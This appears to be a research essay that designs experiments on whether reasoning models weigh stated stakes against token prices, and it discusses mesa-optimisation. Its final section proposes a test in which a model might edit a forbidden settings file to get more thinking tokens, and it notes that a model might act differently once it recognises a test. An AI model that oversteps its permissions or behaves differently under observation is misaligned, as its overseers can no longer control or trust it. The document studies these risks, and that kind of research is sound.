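Researchers would begin by measuring how much thinking helps on each of several hundred problems. Zhou and colleagues argue that they should compare the answer a model would give now with the answer it would reach by continuing the same trace. Averaging accuracy over the traces still running at each length can mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 traces end early and 90% of them are right, while the other 20 run on and only 30% are right. Accuracy then seems to fall from 78% to 30%, though no trace has gone from a right answer to a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues think this effect explains much of the decline in accuracy that earlier studies reported. In their experiments, continuing a trace rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one, but they tested only mathematics and models with up to 8 billion parameters.

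The researchers would use these measurements to pick three kinds of problems: those where accuracy is still rising when the model usually stops, those where it has levelled off by then, and those where thinking never helps. They should pick them using different runs from the main test, because otherwise some problems would qualify only because of a few lucky runs.

The model would then attempt each problem under nine combinations of stakes and price, each in a new conversation. The prompt would state the score as the value of a right answer minus the cost of the thinking. If one unit of stakes is $1 and one unit of price is 1 cent per 1,000 tokens, the exponential example with a time scale of 2,000 tokens gives these best lengths:

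| Value of a right answer | 1 cent per 1,000 tokens | 10 cents per 1,000 | $1 per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 | 6,800 | 2,200 | 0 |
| $10 | 11,400 | 6,800 | 2,200 |
| $100 | 16,000 | 11,400 | 6,800 |

The ratio of stakes to price is the same in all three cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, so thinking length should be the same too. Multiplying the stakes by ten should lengthen thinking by as much as multiplying the price by ten shortens it. Researchers can test this by fitting a regression to the number of thinking tokens *n*:

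$$\log n = a + \beta_S \log S + \beta_c \log c, \qquad \beta_S = -\beta_c > 0$$

The effects of stakes and cost on thinking length should be equal and opposite whatever the shape of the gain curve, because the best length depends only on the ratio of stakes to cost. (If a model sometimes doesn't think at all, the researchers would need to add a small constant to the lengths before taking logarithms.) Stakes should also matter most on problems where more thinking still raises accuracy, and not at all where thinking never helps.

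A model that responds only to difficulty would think for the same length in all nine cells. A model that imitates how people write about important things would think longer further down the table, even along the diagonal. A model that thinks longer whenever it sees a large number would also think longer as the price rises, which is the clearest sign that it isn't weighing costs against benefits.

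A model that weighs costs and benefits could still fail the diagonal test if it values right answers beyond the stated stakes. Suppose training has made it treat every right answer as worth an extra $20. The three diagonal cells then have effective stakes of $21, $30 and $120, and the best length falls from 12,900 tokens to 9,000 and then 7,200. The price would seem to matter more than the stakes. Researchers can allow for this by estimating the extra value from the data, as long as one value fits all nine cells. With a different value for each cell, the account would fit any result.

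### The number of samples

Suppose the logarithm of thinking length has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5% change at the usual 5% significance level. A 5% change is 0.0488 on a natural-log scale, so each condition needs:

$$\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.3^2}{0.0488^2} \approx 590 \text{ samples}$$

Nine conditions would take about 5,300 responses. At 7,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, they would cost about $370. If the standard deviation were 0.5, each condition would need about 1,650 responses.

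The changes in the table are far larger than 5%. Raising the stakes from $1 to $10 at the lowest price lengthens thinking by 68%, which researchers could detect with about six samples per condition. The larger sample is useful because a real model may respond only weakly, and because some of the predictions are of no change. A small experiment would likewise find no difference along the diagonal, so that result alone isn't enough to confirm the prediction. If the true difference is zero, the researchers would need about 650 samples per condition for an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 5%.

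Using many problems is better than running a few problems many times. If the effect of the stakes varies between problems with a standard deviation of 0.1, running 590 problems once each gives close to an 80% chance of detecting a 5% average change, while running 59 problems ten times each gives about 60%. Researchers should also analyse each model separately because, as Belotti and colleagues note, positive responses in some models and negative responses in others can cancel out in the average.

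*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how thinking changes the way models read "some" and "or", is a good template for the rest of the method. It registered its main tests in advance and accounted for the similarity between repeated answers to the same item. It also matched its control sentences to the length of the sentence being tested, 26 tokens, and separately reported an earlier run that had used a 16-token control. Such a difference in length could matter in a test of stakes, since even irrelevant text can change how long a model thinks.

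### Controls

Some prompts should contain large numbers that don't affect the best length of reasoning. For example, a prompt could offer a payment that the model receives whether it is right or wrong, mention a fixed fee of $100 that the user has already paid, or say that the problem comes from a collection of 100,000. None of these should change the model's effort.

Prizes in an invented currency can help test whether a model responds to a prize's value or to the size of the number in the prompt. One prompt might offer 5 "dorins" worth $20 each and another 500 "pells" worth 20 cents each. Both prizes are worth $100, so a model that responds to value should think equally long about each. A third prompt could offer 500 pells worth 2 cents each, for a total of only $10. In separate runs, the researchers would ask the model what each prize is worth, to check that it can do the conversion.

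Revealing the stakes partway through the thinking gives an even closer comparison. With an open model, researchers can stop a trace after 3,000 tokens, copy it, and insert a message stating different stakes into each copy. The copies then share the same problem and the same reasoning up to that point. If the messages set the price at 10 cents per 1,000 tokens, the model in the exponential example should stop at once when the answer is worth $1, write about 3,800 more tokens when it is worth $10, and write about 8,400 more when it is worth $100. The tokens already written are a sunk cost and shouldn't affect the decision. The interruption itself could change the thinking, so another copy should receive a message of the same length with no information about payoffs.

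The pool also needs problems that look harder or easier than they are. For example, a prompt could ask in olympiad style for the remainder when the product of the first 2,026 whole numbers is divided by 1,013. The answer is zero, because 1,013 is one of the numbers in the product. Short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer would look easier than they are. If effort is sensitive to costs and benefits, how strongly it responds to the stakes should depend on the measured gain from thinking, not on the problem's wording.

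Finally, the researchers need to know whether the model can adjust the length of its thinking at all. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 did not reliably keep to a thinking budget stated in its prompt. If a model can't think less when told to, its failure to respond to a price is weak evidence that it ignores the price. The researchers should therefore include a condition in which they simply ask the model to think as little as possible. Training can improve this control. The same study trained a model with a penalty for missing its budget, and in one example the model checked mid-reasoning whether it was still within the limit.

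### Models whose policy is known

A test is more convincing if it gives the right result for models whose behaviour is already understood. Researchers could train one model to weigh stated stakes against stated prices and another to adjust its effort to difficulty alone, then run the full experiment on both. If the first model failed, that would show the test can miss cost-benefit sensitivity, and if the second passed, that would show a model can pass using only a difficulty heuristic.

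Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, have come close to building the first model. They put a line such as "We'll get 3 points for correctly answering the question" in each prompt, with between 1 and 5 points, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one version, a response of *n* tokens to a question worth *p* points earned:

$$R = \text{correct} - \frac{\lambda}{p}\,n$$

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying the reward by *p* gives *p* points for a right answer minus *λ* per token, so the best length is the same as if the stakes were *p* and the penalty per token were fixed.

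With the penalty *λ* at 0.0001, the trained model ignored the points. With *λ* at 0.001, it wrote more when a question was worth more points, but only within a narrow range, and its responses averaged under 2,000 tokens on every set of problems. The smaller penalty may have given the model too little incentive to learn to adjust its length to the points. In the exponential example, the best length at that penalty rises from 2,200 tokens for 1 point to 5,400 for 5 points, but a model that used the best single length for all questions would lose only about 5% of the possible gain from thinking. Training a reference model would require a wider range of stakes and a penalty that varies independently of them.

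The main method in the study produces another equally useful reference model. It rewards a correct answer only if the response is shorter than a certain fraction of the average correct response to that question, and the fraction rises with the points the question is worth. A model trained this way wrote more when more points were at stake, but it could do so by multiplying its usual length by a factor that depends on the points. It would then pass a simple test of stakes but should fail the full experiment, because the multiplier would apply even where more thinking no longer helps.

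Kleinman and colleagues also used a version of the prompt that requested a percentage of effort. Early in training, the model wrote about the same amount whatever the percentage, so it had to learn to respond. After training only on mathematics, it also responded to the percentage on science questions and law school admission tests. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just memorised lengths for mathematics, although it had seen the instruction in training. A harder test would be to train a model on some combinations of stakes and price, then test it on the others and in new currencies.

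The researchers would have to check that the reference model had learned the intended policy, because the model that Ding and colleagues trained at several cost ratios learned the same habit at every ratio. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes a setting where this check is easier. An assistant decides whether to answer a question or ask for clarification, and the prompt states the cost of each. For any question and set of costs, researchers can find the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward and compare it with the assistant's choices.

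Researchers could also test their analysis on a system much simpler than a language model. In *When to Plan* (2026), an agent chooses between acting on reflex, which takes one unit of time per action, and planning *k* steps ahead, which adds *αk* units to the time the *k* actions take. The experimenter sets *α* and therefore knows exactly how much time planning adds.

For the model that follows difficulty alone, researchers could use a length penalty that depends on how often the model solves a question. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) includes such a penalty in its training for reasoning about videos:

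$$0.2 \times \frac{\text{length}}{512} \times \text{share of attempts solved}$$

The original formula has an extra factor for the style of reasoning, which is 1 for direct answers. The penalty for a 1,024-token response is 0.4 if the model solves the question every time, but only 0.1 if it solves it a quarter of the time. The penalty for length therefore shrinks as questions get harder, and it does not depend on the stakes. *LAPO* (2025) instead uses the lengths of a model's successful solutions to teach it how much reasoning each problem needs.

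Both reference models should be trained on the same prompts, including the stakes and prices. For the model that follows difficulty, these numbers would be random and not affect the reward. Any difference between the two models would then come from what training rewarded, not from different exposure to such prompts.

### Making difficulty and benefit conflict

In ordinary training, difficulty and benefit usually go together, so a model can do well by following either. The same is true of De Sabbata and colleagues' training, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) cites as evidence that models can learn to adapt their reasoning.

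*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar ambiguity. An agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might have learned to go to doors or to red things. Nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door beside a red object that isn't a door.

An equivalent for thinking would be a training set in which extra thinking rarely helps on difficult-looking problems but often helps on simple-looking ones. The difficult-looking problems could lack a necessary fact, while the simple-looking ones could contain a trap. The reward would include a penalty for each token. Zhao and colleagues created part of this mismatch between difficulty and the value of thinking when they trained a model to skip the problems it kept failing, since the model then did best by working least on the hardest problems.

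If training only reverses the relationship between how hard a problem looks and how much thinking helps, a model could learn the opposite shortcut and think less whenever a problem looks hard. The researchers should therefore train a second copy on problems where appearance and benefit are unrelated, then test both copies on new kinds of problem. A copy that still thinks longer where its measured gain is larger has probably learned something about benefit, while one that goes by appearance has learned a shortcut. The new problems must give the model some way to tell whether thinking will help, or even a perfect policy would look like guesswork.

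### Changing the stakes inside the model

Behaviour can't directly show whether a network compares gains with costs. To investigate that, researchers would have to find where the network represents each quantity, change one of them, and see whether thinking length moves as the comparison predicts. A model that made the comparison would keep thinking while the next token's expected benefit exceeded its price. On a log scale:

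$$\log S + \log p'(n) > \log c$$

Here *p′(n)* is the expected gain in accuracy from one more token. Raising the represented stakes tenfold should have the same effect as raising the represented gain tenfold, and raising the represented price tenfold should cancel either change. These trade-offs should hold even if the network does not use logarithms.

Researchers could find the model's representation of the stakes by comparing pairs of prompts with different payoffs, then check that the same pattern identifies the stakes in a currency they hadn't used. They could find its representation of expected gain by training a probe to predict how much continuing a trace would help, after removing what difficulty and length alone could predict. They would then copy the stakes component from a $100 prompt into a $1 prompt and use other probes to check that the representation of the problem, including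 its difficulty, had stayed the same. Otherwise the model might think longer because it represented the problem as harder, or because the change had made its tone more cautious, as happened with the direction that Cahyono and Subramanian found.

Finding a representation doesn't show that the model uses it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) extracted a direction linked to backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and goes back. The direction was similar in a reasoning model and the base model it came from (cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical), but adding it made only the reasoning model backtrack.

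The results of two existing interventions on difficulty seem to conflict. Sheng and colleagues changed the length of thinking by adding or subtracting the difference between activations on hard and easy questions. Adding a moderate amount also raised accuracy on a set of competition problems by up to 5.8 percentage points, so at least some of the extra thinking was useful. Gjølbye and colleagues tried a similar intervention at nine strengths on programming problems, but the average length stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens and changed no more than with random directions.

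The most likely explanation is that the two groups changed different things. Gjølbye and colleagues first removed whatever log length could predict in both the activations and the difficulty ratings. Their direction therefore represented the part of difficulty unrelated to length, while Sheng and colleagues' direction also contained signals linked to length. The tasks and methods also differed, so this isn't certain. But the contrast shows why a probe may detect difficulty well using a direction that has no influence on when thinking stops.

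A longer reasoning trace is weak evidence of cost-benefit sensitivity on its own, because it isn't hard to lengthen a model's thinking. *ThinkEdit* (2025) extracted a direction for reasoning length from 1,000 grade-school problems. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) found that changing one group of layers gave almost linear control over length, though large changes made the text break down. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) pushed models towards or away from using a tool, and in most cases their reasoning got longer as they resisted the change or tried to justify it. An intervention on stakes could have the same side effect.

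The intervention should therefore reproduce the pattern in the table. Raising the represented stakes should lengthen thinking, and lowering them should shorten it. Thinking length should not change when the stakes and the price rise together, or when the stakes rise on a problem where thinking never helps. A general control over length would fail the last two tests. Researchers could also intervene only while the model is thinking, and not while it writes the final answer, as *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did in a study of emotion and risky choices. In several of that study's tasks, changing only the thinking had broadly the same effect on choices as changing all the generated text.

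### From behaviour to internal structure

A model that passed every behavioural test, including those with new currencies and misleading problems, would have cost-benefit sensitivity, and users could predict how its effort would respond to a new price. It might still not be an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system meets this definition depends on its internal structure, not on its behaviour.

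Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching. They call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve its "behavioural objective", and point out that even a brick has one, since it can be described as having the objective of behaving exactly as it does. The objective that a learned optimiser uses in its search is its "mesa-objective", which can differ from its behavioural objective.

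A model could produce the table of nine lengths by applying a good rule it learned in training, without comparing any options. It might estimate the usual length for a type of problem and add a fixed amount for each tenfold rise in the ratio of stakes to price. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) shows how that could happen. Model-free learning strengthens actions that lead to reward without predicting their consequences, and in the paper's theoretical model it ties the decision to stop thinking directly to the reward. People may learn in a similar way. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) found that people gradually learn to adapt the amount of planning they do to its costs and benefits.

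The standard reply is that the mechanism doesn't matter for prediction. Economists routinely treat people and firms as if they maximise something, without supposing that anyone solves the equations. If a model's effort follows *Sp(n) − cn*, the formula predicts its behaviour, and so next month's bill, equally well whether the network calculates it or has learned a rule that gives the same result.

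The reply is much weaker when conditions change. A learned rule and a real cost-benefit comparison can agree in all nine cells and then differ when tokens are free, when the stakes are a thousand times higher, or when the payoff depends on something the model has never had to consider. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimiser to keep pursuing its own objective in unfamiliar situations, because it computes its behaviour from that objective. Predicting what a model will do in such situations therefore requires knowing about the mechanism, or at least having tested the behaviour widely.

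Testing a model widely provides some evidence about its internal structure. Separate rules for every currency, price format and type of problem would take up more and more of the network, whereas one comparison could handle them all. Each unfamiliar test the model passes therefore makes separate rules less likely, and a general mechanism for combining stakes, price and expected gain more likely. Passing doesn't establish that the model uses search, because a single formula could also be general.

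Even clear evidence of an internal comparison might not settle whether a model pursues an objective through search. A network that checks whether more thinking is worthwhile considers only two options, stopping and continuing, which is a very small search, if it is one at all. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. The most defensible description of such a model would be that it regulates its thinking by expected benefit and cost.

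### Goals about computation and goals about the world

A system can manage its own computation without having goals about the outside world. The quantity *Sp(n) − cn* depends on how long the system thinks and how likely its answer is to be right, and the system chooses only whether to continue or stop. To go from this to changing the world, it would also need to represent outside actions as ways to improve its score, and choose among them on that basis.

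*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay about building controllable AI from predictive models, distinguishes goal-directed behaviour in a model's output from the model's own goals. A predictor can write a determined schemer's words because they are the most likely text, without sharing the schemer's aims. By the same reasoning, a reasoning trace containing "this isn't worth more time" may only reproduce how someone careful with their time writes. The essay limits this argument to models whose training hasn't disturbed their predictions, so it doesn't directly apply to models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

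In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that a system could count outside resources as its own. They call the line between a system and the rest of the world the Cartesian boundary, and doubt that researchers can locate it from behaviour without deceiving the model about its situation. They hope that training will more naturally produce the right boundary, or that researchers will be able to inspect the boundary inside the network.

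The factorial experiment can't locate this boundary because the model can only think and answer. Researchers could add a condition in which the model can buy more thinking tokens at a stated price, which a cost-benefit account predicts it will do when the stakes are high enough. In a second condition, it could get more tokens only by editing a settings file that the instructions tell it to leave alone. A model that bought tokens but never edited the file would be treating its budget as something to manage within limits. If it edited the file more often as the stakes rose, its effort to get the answer right would extend beyond thinking to changing its environment. Leaving the file alone would be weaker evidence than editing it, since a model that recognised the test might behave differently elsewhere.
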